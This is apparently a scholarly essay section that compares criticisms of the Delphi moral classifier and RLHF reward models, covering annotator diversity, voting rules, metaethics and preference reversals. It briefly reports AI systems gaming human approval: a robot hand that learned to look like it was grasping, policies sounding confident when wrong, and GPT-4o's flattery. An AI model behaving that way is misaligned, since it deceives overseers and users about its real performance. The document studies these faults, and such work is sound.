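Critics have usually written about either Delphi or reward models, but most of their objections apply to both. The earliest objections concern Delphi. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) revised a response they had first published in 2021, soon after Delphi went online. They call any model of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy" because they think the faults lie in the task itself, so better predictions would not remove them.

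### Advice that isn't about morality

Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee if you are Mormon, and also if you are pregnant. Talat and colleagues point out that these answers concern an allergy, a religious rule and a medical risk, and that none is obviously a moral judgment. The word "should" adds to the confusion, because "Should I do my homework?" can be about what a student wants, what would serve the student's goals, or what the rules require, and only the last could be an ethical question.

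Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, found the same fault in Delphi using material that psychologists had written for people. They gave Delphi 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behavior, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. Human respondents had rated such behavior about 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of the 16 wrong and none discretionary.

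The Delphi team's defense is that psychologists find no coherent line between manners and morals. That may work for rudeness, but it doesn't work for allergies, because someone told "you shouldn't" needs to know whether the danger is to themselves or to somebody else. It doesn't work for the ketchup example either, because Delphi has a class for acts that are up to the individual and didn't use it.

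A reward model mixes more kinds of judgment than Delphi does, but nobody gives its score a moral label, so the objection about mislabeling doesn't apply. But because the model combines these judgments into one score, good formatting can offset bad advice, and nobody chose how much it should. Some developers have partly addressed this by scoring helpfulness and safety separately.

Talat and colleagues also object that a short text leaves out context. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar weakness in preference training. In one project, people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. They couldn't tell when the hand had only moved into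 their line of sight, so it learned to do that instead. Delphi gives a bad answer when it lacks context, whereas a policy trained with a reward model can learn to produce whatever looks good to people missing the same facts as the annotators.

### Can a model issue verdicts without endorsing them?

Talat and colleagues argue that a model that issues moral judgments is normative whatever its developers call it, because calling an act wrong means saying how the world ought to be. The Delphi team presented the system as a model of descriptive ethics, but also wrote of giving machines a "moral textbook". The critics reply that descriptive models don't require textbooks and don't make decisions.

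Jiang and colleagues respond by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the most common answers by country or region. The social scientists who run the survey don't endorse those answers. Jiang and colleagues argue that people can read Delphi's output the same way, and that concluding that the common view is correct requires a further argument.

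The reply does show that someone can predict moral opinion without endorsing it, but the comparison with a survey is weak in other ways. A survey comes with its questions, its sample and the share of people who gave each answer, while Delphi outputs only a judgment such as "it's wrong". A survey also reports only answers that people gave, whereas Delphi answers questions that no annotator was asked, which is how it came to label genocide that creates jobs acceptable.

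If Delphi is a kind of survey, its developers also take on the obligations of running one. Talat and colleagues say the developers should justify their method against established ones, such as ethnographies and behavioral experiments. They add that asking crowdworkers for moral opinions may count as research on human subjects, which an ethics board would have to review.

How people use Delphi's predictions matters more than how Delphi words them. Using Delphi to study the opinions of US crowdworkers is descriptive. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues used its predictions to decide which commands a game-playing agent should learn, they made those predictions a standard of conduct, and the defense that Delphi only describes people's opinions no longer applied. Jiang and colleagues reject Delphi as a source of moral advice for people but propose using it to support other AI systems.

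Reward models are always in this position, since developers build them to change what another model does. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their data reflect the preferences of a specific group, but training still uses those preferences to change a model's behavior, whereas a survey would only report them. The objection is therefore stronger against reward models than against Delphi.

Replacing the verdict with the split among annotators wouldn't help. Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should do when 70% of annotators think an action is right and 30% think it is wrong. In the Moral Machine survey, most respondents preferred that a self-driving car hit an overweight person rather than an athlete. Fraser and colleagues accept this as a fact about people's opinions, but think nobody should program the preference into a car.

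### Conflicting judgments

If annotators disagree, their judgments can't all belong to one coherent moral code. Talat and colleagues conclude that the Delphi team can't praise the diversity of the Norm Bank while deriving norms from it, because the ideal model would then contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues call this argument "philosophically mistaken". They say that a finished set of principles must be consistent, but the judgments people start from need not be. Reflective equilibrium is meant to remove conflicts between those judgments, much as scientists correct conflicting reports with better samples or a better theory.

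The team is right about the method, but their argument supports the Norm Bank as raw material, not Delphi's verdicts, because nobody reconciled the judgments before Delphi learned from them. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies as these theories require. Their later hybrid system does weigh conflicting judgments, although a weighted vote is very different from people reconsidering their views.

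Fraser and colleagues used three psychological questionnaires to test whether Delphi had still learned a coherent outlook from incoherent data. They rewrote each item in several ways, because Delphi is sensitive to wording. On a 44-item questionnaire, Delphi gave most weight to personal rights and freedoms, less to religion and purity, and least to community. On another, it put care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. On the third, it agreed with every statement that everybody's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues describe the result as a "surprisingly consistent ethical framework", with some exceptions.

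The exceptions are considerable. Delphi mostly rejected the claim that an action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition (3.5 points out of 10), but fully accepted that an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures (10 out of 10). The researchers then gave it 15 short stories and compared its answers with those expected from the questionnaires. Delphi refused to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway streetcar, as expected, and it refused in eight other stories to sacrifice one person for the rest. But it approved of pulling a switch that would kill one worker instead of five. It also condemned the acts in all five stories about disgusting behavior that harms nobody, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it. People who base morality mainly on personal freedom and harm usually accept these acts. Delphi's answers therefore matched the questionnaire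 results in only 9 of the 15 stories.

Some of this inconsistency would be ordinary in a person, since many people would pull the switch but not push the man. Fraser and colleagues reply with a remark from Jaques, a critic of the Moral Machine: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." People excuse inconsistency in a friend, but they expect a rule that applies to millions of cases to treat similar cases the same way.

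Reward models have nearly the opposite fault. Rewording a reply can change its score, but the scores always put the same set of replies in a consistent order, even when annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores therefore hide the conflicts that Talat and colleagues wanted people to debate.

### Whose opinions, and from when?

Talat and colleagues deny that morality is like guessing the weight of an ox, where the average of many guesses can be very close to the truth. A majority can share a prejudice, as with hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. Slavery once had wide support, which it lost because dissenters argued against it. The critics use the phrase "populism without democracy" for a model that turns current opinion into verdicts, because it appeals to a majority without letting anyone take part or answer back.

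Jiang and colleagues agree that morality changes. They call Delphi a "neural snapshot" of its training data, say that researchers must keep updating such models, and want principles of equality and dignity to limit what common opinion can decide. This is a good answer to the charge that they mistake common opinion for truth, but it does much less to address concerns about participation. The crowdworkers behind the Norm Bank had no control over how Delphi would use their answers, and users who disagree with a verdict have nobody to argue with. Delphi+ improved on this modestly by letting annotators correct Delphi's answers.

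Delphi follows the majority view of its annotators rather than the public's, so even "populism" is too generous a term. In their 2021 version, Talat and colleagues counted 16 uses of "diverse" in the original Delphi paper and found no evidence that the annotators differed much in age, gender or background. (The 2022 version of the Delphi paper added an appendix on the annotators' demographics for the source datasets that had recorded them.) Fraser and colleagues note that Delphi's answers resemble the morality of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who did most of the labeling. Rystrøm's rough audit of Delphi's politics gave a similar result.

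An early version of Delphi called aborting a baby "murder", and version 1.0.4 called it "acceptable". In a 2021 Pew poll, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most cases, so either verdict leaves out the views of tens of millions of people. Fraser and colleagues attribute this to averaging annotations into a single label. That can't be the whole explanation, because much of the Norm Bank has only one person's answer per case. Two other causes seem at least as likely: the small pool of annotators, and the fact that Delphi outputs only its most probable answer.

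Reward models have the same problems of age and representation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the training signal stops changing once developers have collected the preference data, so the finished model keeps optimizing for a "static snapshot of preferences" while its users and the world change. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain, just as they could update Delphi, but in both cases they decide when opinion has changed enough to justify the expense.

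Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) call the lack of representation a "tyranny of the crowdworker" in *Personalisation within bounds*. Five contractors supplied half of the data for one OpenAI project, and roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of an early Anthropic dataset. A companion review, *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), finds that most of the studies it covers used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a language model. Delphi is hardly more representative, since 137 crowdworkers wrote the rules behind most of the Norm Bank.

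Kirk and colleagues also say that these workers live mainly in the United States, but Casper and colleagues report that about half of the annotators for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi. These annotators don't represent the world's users either, but a critic can't assume that every reward model has Delphi's American outlook. Several studies found that language models became more politically one-sided after RLHF, often in a liberal direction. Casper and colleagues say the cause is unclear, though they note that OpenAI picked annotators partly for agreement with its own researchers.

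Researchers have since built broader datasets, such as PRISM and Community Alignment, which partly address this criticism. Kirk and colleagues prefer to let each user's feedback shape the model, within limits set by law and the company, but they warn that this could reinforce people's biases and divide society further. This approach suits reward models better than moral classifiers, because a user who asks whether an act is wrong usually wants more than their own opinion back.

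### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) starts from the idea that developers who merge many people's judgments are in effect running an election. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues call the usual method a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". They want developers to use the results of social choice theory, a field in which researchers have spent decades studying methods for turning individual views into joint decisions.

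They give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares each pair separately. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which forms a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

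Each option therefore wins under one of three reasonable rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result implies that a standard reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank C first, as the Borda count does. Its developers would have chosen C over A and B without realizing it.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. The conditions are that the rule works for any set of rankings, produces a complete and consistent order, puts A above B if everybody does, and orders A and B based only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that the last condition should be given up.

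Delphi avoids Arrow's theorem for single verdicts because majority voting works well when the only options are "okay" and "wrong." But when several claims are connected, majorities can reach logically inconsistent conclusions, a finding by List and Pettit that Conitzer and colleagues cite. For example, suppose three annotators judge three claims about the suspicious partner.

| Annotator | Reading the messages breaks trust | Breaking trust is always wrong | Reading the messages is wrong |
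|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when every annotator is consistent, the majority can accept both premises of an argument and reject its conclusion. Careful annotators and more data wouldn't prevent this, so some of Delphi's contradictions could come from majority voting.

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that developers could select annotators the way organizers select members of a citizens' assembly, or let the people a system affects elect representatives. Another of their suggestions is to use a rule that picks several winners. A chatbot asked about a partner's messages would then list the few answers that best cover people's views, instead of giving everyone the same one. On a contested moral question, that seems better than a bare verdict or the highest-scoring reply.

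Talat and colleagues would probably not be satisfied, since a fairer count would still have no debate before it. Casper and colleagues are more sympathetic. They observe that democracies also fail to satisfy everyone, yet people tend to accept their results more readily than those of less democratic systems. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, similarly describes the aim as finding fair principles for including people's different values. It also warns that classical voting theory misses some distinctive features of alignment. Developers can use the theory to work out what a rule will do, but somebody still has to decide which properties matter most.

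### Are preferences the wrong target?

A better way of combining people's judgments does not help if they were asked the wrong question. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that human preferences are only evidence about those standards.

The researchers argue that an annotator who picks the less harmful of two replies is judging how well each reply meets a standard, not reporting a personal wish. Someone might judge which of two knives is the better knife in much the same way. The researchers call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, and distinguish them from judgments about what would benefit the annotator and what the annotator thinks best all things considered. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and most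 say yes. Adding up the answers may fairly measure enjoyment, but it doesn't show that the chatbot should write the stories.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are too unstable to be a target. They change as people learn and reflect, and they can adapt to bad circumstances. A person in a controlling relationship, for instance, might come to prefer replies that excuse the partner. Theories of rational choice describe how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are worth having.

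They propose instead the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't presume to know what a person values, leaves hard choices to that person, puts deeper values ahead of passing requests, and respects other people. In the running example, the partner's privacy would count even though the partner isn't the one asking. A reward model trained on the suspicious user's satisfaction might give that privacy no weight.

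The researchers admit that much of this is already happening. They say that, in practice, RLHF teaches role-specific standards, but developers describe it badly. They also accept reward scores for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. The objection therefore applies mainly to how developers explain their work, and less to the work itself.

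The explanation for disagreement still matters because it affects what developers should do. If annotators report their tastes, the obvious remedy is a fair sample of the public. If they judge whether a reply is harmful, some of them may be wrong, and the people most likely to be harmed may deserve more weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor this weighting for judgments of harm, so they disagree with critics who mainly want a more representative group of annotators.

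The proposal is weakest on who sets the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on them, but offer no settled procedure for doing so. Developers have since moved toward written standards, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution, but the companies wrote these documents themselves.

The objection to preferences mostly doesn't apply to Delphi, because its annotators mostly judged what is right or wrong, not what they would like. The point about roles does apply. Keeping quiet about a friend's affair may be a matter of loyalty, while a doctor who learns of the same affair from a patient has a professional duty not to reveal it. Delphi takes account of the role only if the user mentions it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite the Delphi paper as an example of the hope that models will learn moral reasoning from moral judgments. They doubt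 that imitation is reliable, and suggest using formal systems of argument to check a model's reasoning. Kilov and colleagues did something similar but less formal in their experiments, where people assessed models' explanations.

### Who answers for the output?

Talat and colleagues argue that nobody can be held responsible for the verdicts Delphi produces by combining thousands of crowdworkers' judgments. Crowdworkers can explain and defend their own judgments, but none of them gave Delphi's verdict on a new case or knows about it, and the model can't explain or defend it either. Talat and colleagues add that some laws, such as the European Union's data protection law, let citizens challenge automated decisions, but that a person can't easily challenge a moral prediction hidden inside a larger system.

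Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi should not be an independent moral authority, that people must decide whether and how to apply it, and that they support regulation against misuse. In this reply, they assign responsibility to whoever uses the system and say little about the responsibility of those who built it.

The Allen Institute was accountable for Delphi in the way that any manufacturer is for its product. It put Delphi online, and when people complained, it added warnings and changed some of the answers. The objection that "nobody is accountable" is therefore too strong. But nobody can give the reasons for a particular Delphi verdict, and this is a more serious defect in a moral judgment than in, say, a weather forecast.

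The same holds for reward models, whose annotators are one step further from the output. The company is clearly responsible for its chatbot, but a user who dislikes a reply can't find out which judgments led to it. Casper and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose, to the public or to auditors, how they chose and trained annotators, what kind of feedback they collected, how the reward model handles disagreement among annotators, and how they tested it. They also discuss responsibility toward the annotators, noting that OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than two dollars an hour for distressing work.

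Written standards help here more than disclosing the data would. A critic can quote a sentence from a published constitution and ask the company to defend it, but Delphi and ordinary reward models have no such text to quote.

### The charge of hubris

The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan criticized the Delphi team itself in a 2022 article for the Carnegie Council, an ethics organization. They found that Delphi classified spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Other users had found that it gave a negative judgment of "violently" mashing potatoes to feed one's children. The site gained a disclaimer within days and later required users to tick three boxes before asking a question. Allen and Karlan ask why the team hadn't foreseen these problems. Microsoft had already withdrawn its chatbot Tay within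 24 hours of release because of its racist and sexist posts.

They attribute it to "disciplinary hubris". The original Delphi paper called attempts to apply ethical theories to real situations "arbitrary and simplistic". It rejected top-down rules in favor of bottom-up learning without mentioning two decades of research on both, which had concluded that neither would be enough alone. Allen co-wrote some of that research, including the 2009 book *Moral Machines* with Wendell Wallach. In a Carnegie Council interview, he also gave philosophers part of the blame, saying that they qualify their statements so heavily, and have so many competing theories, that they can't tell an engineer which one to build.

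The team acted on this criticism. The 2022 version of the paper includes a philosopher, Regina Rini, as an author, cites Wallach and Allen repeatedly, and says that machine morality should combine both approaches. The team then built the hybrid system with Gert's principles.

The complaint about scholarship, though not the one about tone, also applies to reward models. Their developers had been combining people's choices for years before researchers pointed out that they were using an eighteenth-century voting rule. Like Allen and Karlan, though more politely, Conitzer and colleagues offer their field as a way to avoid "naïve mistakes and reinventing the wheel".

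### Limits that come from training on approval

Most of the objections so far were first made against Delphi or apply easily to it. Casper and colleagues also list problems that arise because a reward model is used to train another system. They call a problem tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if the solution would no longer be RLHF, though they admit that the distinction is not sharp.

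One of the fundamental problems is that people can't reliably judge difficult work. In one study, people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. People can also be misled. A reward model learns what annotators approve of, so a policy can raise its score by sounding confident when it is wrong. Both problems were smaller for Delphi's annotators, because a phrase like "running the blender at 5am" takes no expertise to judge and isn't written to persuade anyone.

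Casper and colleagues also give an example of why it matters that comparisons don't record how strongly annotators prefer one reply to another. They imagine one type of reply that annotators always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 when they notice its merits (40% of the time) and at 0 when they don't. The second type is worth 4 on average, but annotators will prefer the first 60% of the time. Yes-or-no verdicts wouldn't help, since all annotators might accept the first type and only 40% the second. Numerical ratings would help, but people use rating scales inconsistently.

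Some of Casper and colleagues' points about reward models apply equally to Delphi. Developers usually evaluate a reward model by asking people whether they approve of the resulting policy. Since the training also relies on human approval, the test misses the same errors, and Delphi's best-known score has the same problem. Casper and colleagues also warn that a fixed set of labels may not include the answer an annotator wants to give. Delphi's three classes, for example, don't include "it depends" or "wrong, but understandable".

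When preferences differ, a standard reward model can rank the majority's favorite second, as the Borda result shows, so their claim that "the majority wins" needs a correction. The majority's choice wins more reliably when there are only two options, as with many of Delphi's verdicts.

Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with several safeguards that are unlikely to fail at the same time, rather than abandoning it. Laboratories have since added rules, graders and, for mathematics and code, programs that check answers. No program can check a moral answer, so the limits of human approval remain a problem for moral questions.

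### Did reward models escape because their moral content is hidden?

Delphi drew criticism within days of its release, and newspapers including *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* covered it. Researchers had been training language models on human preferences since 2019 with far less public criticism. One possible explanation is that anyone can read "it's okay" beside a description of genocide and take offense, while nobody outside the laboratory sees a reward model's score.

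Anyone could test Delphi by typing a sentence, and a screenshot was enough to show a bad answer. Talat and colleagues predicted that moral judgments would be harder to contest inside a larger system, which is where a reward model makes its judgments.

Kirk and colleagues in March 2023, and Casper and colleagues that July, later made several of the same complaints about reward models that Delphi had met: too few annotators, too little diversity, and disagreement lost through averaging. Reward scores were as hidden in 2023 as they had been in 2019, but many more people were affected, since ChatGPT had gained more than 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022. The timing suggests that criticism had more to do with how widely a system was used than with how visible its moral content was.

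Other moral classifiers are also evidence against the explanation. Models trained on ETHICS give explicit moral verdicts, and Talat and colleagues extend many of their objections to these models. But they built their critique around Delphi because it was prominent and had already attracted public criticism. Explicit verdicts were evidently not enough to cause a scandal without a public website and a name that suggested an oracle.

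Delphi's developers also invited moral criticism by writing that it showed "strong moral reasoning capabilities", whereas InstructGPT's developers mostly promised a model that follows instructions. Much preference data is about style, so some of Delphi's critics would have had less to object to in a reward model trained on it.

Hidden scores seem to have affected the kind of criticism reward models receive more than the amount. Talat and colleagues, writing about Delphi, say that building one moral standard out of many people's judgments is a category error. Casper and colleagues call fitting one reward function to a whole society a "fundamentally misspecified problem". The fault is much the same, but the first description makes it sound like a matter for public debate about ethics and the second like a problem for engineers. When a reward model's effects become visible, ordinary users readily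 object, as they did to GPT-4o's flattery, but they complain about the chatbot and not the reward signal behind it. Outsiders can now examine published reward models, which is how researchers found the stereotypes and inherited values described earlier, but they can't examine the private ones behind the most widely used chatbots.

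## Does the choice of model settle whether moral judgments are beliefs or preferences?

"Reading your partner's messages is wrong" looks like a statement that could be true or false, just as "this ox weighs 1,200 pounds" is, whereas choosing tea over coffee is neither. A classifier learns from verdicts and a reward model learns from choices, but that may not mean that the classifier treats moral judgments as beliefs and the reward model treats them as preferences. If it did, a laboratory would take a side in an old philosophical dispute just by deciding how to collect its data.

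The inference works only if a sentence such as "it's wrong" always states a belief and a choice between two options always expresses what somebody likes. Philosophers have disputed the first assumption since the 1930s, and the second is false for some datasets described earlier.

### Choices can be mistaken

Someone picking the longer of two lines can choose wrongly, and the same may be true of someone picking the more ethical of two acts. Psychologists often call such judgments preferences anyway. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, define a preference as a judgment that one option is superior to another on some dimension, in their case how ethical it is. They contrast this with what patients want for their own treatment, which they call a matter of personal preference and not ethics. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive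 judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022) also uses "preferences" for a ranking of options by how right they are.

Whether an answer concerns morality or taste depends on the question. Crowdworkers for SCRUPLES said which of two actions was less ethical. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember, participants compared two replies and picked the one they would prefer to receive. Questions about a single item can also concern either morality or taste.

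| Question | One item | Two items |
|---|---|---|
| What is right? | "Is reading the messages wrong?" | "Which of these actions is less ethical?" |
| What would you like? | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply | "Which reply would you prefer to receive?" |

Delphi learned mostly from questions like the one at the top left. Reward models learn from a mixture of the two on the right. Picking the less harmful reply is arguably a moral judgment, but picking the livelier short story is not.

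### What "it's wrong" might express

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. Moral realists add that some of them are true regardless of what anyone thinks. A cognitivist doesn't have to be a realist. J. L. Mackie, for example, argued in *Ethics* (1977) that people who make moral judgments sincerely believe in objective values, but that no such values exist, so the judgments are false.

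Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer argued that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" only shows the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror would. Charles Stevenson, in *Ethics and Language* (1944), added that people also use moral words to influence others, so "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well". On this view two people can agree on every fact about an act and still disagree about it morally, much as a couple can know everything about two restaurants and disagree about where to eat. Allan Gibbard's version, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), is less about raw feeling. Someone who calls an act wrong expresses acceptance of norms by which whoever did it should feel guilty and others should be angry.

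The best-known objection comes from Peter Geach. A person can say "If reading the messages is wrong, then paying somebody else to read them is wrong" without disapproving of either act, so the word "wrong" must contribute something here besides disapproval.

Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism, set out in *Spreading the Word* (1984), is partly an answer to Geach. Blackburn starts from attitudes, as Ayer did, and tries to show that people are still entitled to talk about moral truth, error and logic. On his view, someone who says "It's true that reading the messages is wrong" is endorsing the same attitude again, and someone who says "I might be wrong about that" is conceding that the attitude might not survive better information or more careful thought. The conditional expresses a view about which attitudes go together, in this case that anyone who condemns reading the messages should also condemn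 paying for it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this works, and about how much a quasi-realist would then differ from a realist.

An expressivist can therefore train a moral classifier without inconsistency. In the running example, six annotators express disapproval of reading the messages and four do not. The classifier's training loss depends only on which label each annotator gave, not on whether the annotator was stating a belief or expressing an attitude. The expressivist can also call Delphi accurate, in the sense that its answers match people's answers.

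### What a choice might measure

A realist can accept comparisons just as easily. People can often tell which of two stones is heavier by lifting them, even if they would guess both weights badly. They might likewise see that reading a partner's messages is worse than asking directly, but not know exactly how bad it is.

Suppose that every act has a real degree of goodness, g, and that annotators perceive it with random errors. If the errors have a suitable distribution, then

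P(A over B) = σ(g(A) − g(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with goodness in place of the reward score. With enough comparisons, the differences between a reward model's scores would match the real differences in goodness. The scores would not identify the point at which acts become wrong, because comparisons don't fix a zero point.

The formula suits this realist better than it suits someone who thinks annotators are reporting their tastes. It treats dissent as noise, which makes sense if annotators are all trying to perceive the same quantity, but people who simply like different things aren't misperceiving anything. Training a classifier on soft labels requires weaker assumptions, because the classifier can predict that 60% of people will say "wrong" whether or not they are all estimating the same thing.

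That inference therefore gets the two models' assumptions almost backward. Still, developers can use either model whether they think moral judgments are beliefs or preferences. An expressivist can treat a reward score as a summary of attitudes that vary from moment to moment, and a realist can treat the 60–40 split as a prediction that four people in ten will be mistaken.

### The ox and the jar of marbles

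One published exchange on this question concerns the ox mentioned earlier. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a contest at a livestock show in which nearly 800 people guessed the ox's weight. Individual guesses varied widely, but the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight.

Talat and colleagues use this case to explain when crowdsourcing works. An ox has a single weight, and anyone with a scale can check it. They argue that morality is not an empirical question of this kind, and that treating it like "cow-weighing" is a category error.

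Jiang and colleagues reply with a different guessing game, in which people guess the number of marbles in a jar. A single guess may be far off, but the average of many is often close. A realist could hope that moral judgments converge on a moral truth in the same way. An anti-realist could treat the collected judgments as a first approximation of the material from which people construct a morality. Jiang and colleagues say their method, which they base on Rawls, is compatible with both readings, and they decline to choose between them.

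Talat and colleagues' charge of a category error could mean two things. It could mean that no moral truth exists for an average to approach. That would require an argument against realism, but they mostly offer examples of opinions that changed, such as the old acceptance of slavery. A realist would say that people were wrong about slavery and later corrected the mistake. The charge could also mean that nobody can check a moral answer the way they can check a weight on a scale, so an average might be close to the truth but nobody could confirm it. Their remark that widespread hostility to Roma people is unethical does not settle which they mean, since realists and quasi-realists can both say that a majority is wrong.

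Jiang and colleagues are right that someone can collect moral judgments without first deciding what moral judgments are. Their comparison with marbles is much weaker, because they say only that judgments "may converge" on a truth, without specifying the conditions. The comparison also fits Delphi poorly, because most cases in the Norm Bank probably have only one person's answer. The model can therefore pool opinions only by generalizing across similar cases.

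LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue more broadly that tests of whether an AI system is ethical implicitly assume moral realism, usually without justification. They prefer to talk about "values", because researchers then have to specify whose values they mean. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a test score as a measure of how ethical a system is. It is less fair to a test of agreement, such as the one on which Delphi scored 92.8%, which assumes only that people gave certain answers. Even a researcher who speaks of "correct" moral answers may be a quasi-realist rather than a realist.

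### What averaging needs in order to find a truth

Suppose the realist is right and there is something for the average to approach. Whether it gets there depends on the errors. Let each guess be the truth plus a bias b that everybody shares, plus an individual error with variance s². If the individual errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of n guesses has an expected squared error of

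b² + s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 100 people, a typical individual error of 100 pounds, no shared bias and no correlation between errors, the average is typically off by 10 pounds. If the correlation ρ is 0.25, the average is typically off by about 51 pounds, and adding a million more people would barely reduce that error. A larger crowd does not reduce the shared bias b.

Moral verdicts usually come as labels rather than numbers, so the closer parallel is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each person has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, independently of the others, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%. But if a common prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority in the group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

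The data behind both kinds of model fall far short of these ideal conditions. The 137 workers who wrote the rules for Social Chemistry lived in the same country and probably shared many assumptions. Commenters on a forum read each other's comments. Annotators of chatbot replies work from the same instructions, and many favor flattering replies. Agreement among such people is only weak evidence that they are right.

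Researchers can detect some of the random error in moral judgments by asking people the same question twice, though they have no independent measure that would reveal a shared bias. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one person's death to save five others. On average, 14% of the answers crossed the midpoint of the rating scale, for example from "should do it" to "should not do it". If incompatible answers about the same act can't both be correct, at least one answer in each of these pairs was wrong, which means at least 7% of all the answers were wrong. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, this is a problem for quasi-realists as well as realists. Averaging people's answers would reduce this random error, but not a shared bias.

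An anti-realist who wants to construct a morality from human judgments instead needs those judgments to come from the people whose morality is in question. The judgments don't need independent errors, because on this view they aren't estimates of anything. Someone also has to construct the morality from them, which Delphi doesn't do.

### Do people answer differently when they compare?

People sometimes give verdicts that conflict with their own choices. This might well happen if verdicts revealed beliefs and choices revealed preferences, but the pattern of conflicts suggests another explanation.

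In the earlier finding by Bansal and colleagues, marks and choices disagreed on 58% of pairs, but they favored opposite replies in only about 14%. The other mismatches involved ties. Separate groups of 13 crowdworkers did the two tasks, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people.

Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate both replies side by side, each from 1 to 7. These ratings conflicted with the ratings given to replies seen separately just as often, 58% of the time, although both tasks used the same scale. Seeing the alternative seems to have mattered more than choosing a reply instead of rating it.

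In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the same annotators marked each of two replies from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness, then said which reply was better and by how much. The difference between the helpfulness marks correlated closely with the strength of the preference (0.90). When the marks were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one reply in 45.5% of cases. Here the comparison mostly added detail to the marks and seldom contradicted them. The design partly explains the close match, since people who have just marked two replies will probably try to make their preference fit the marks.

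Unlike these studies, Lemli and Landy's asked about right and wrong. It used nine pairs of programs for treating an invented cancer. In each pair, one program saved more patients and the other spared them an unpleasant symptom, such as eczema or chest pain. Some participants chose the program they thought was more ethical to fund, and others rated both. A third group did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing survival rate so that the two programs would be equally ethical. The researchers used this number to work out which of the original programs each person favored.

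| Task, with both programs in view | Favored the program that saved more lives |
|---|---|
| Choosing one | 57% |
| Rating both | 62% |
| Matching | 85% |

The difference between choosing and rating was not statistically significant, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one. The matching task, which made people think about numbers, had a large effect. This effect was smaller but still significant when the same people did two of the tasks about two weeks apart. Depending on the pair of programs, 40% to 51% of those who expressed a view both times reversed it, far more than the 14% in the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, where the question stayed the same. However, Lemli and Landy had deliberately made their options hard to rank, so more people would have changed their answers even if the question had stayed the same.

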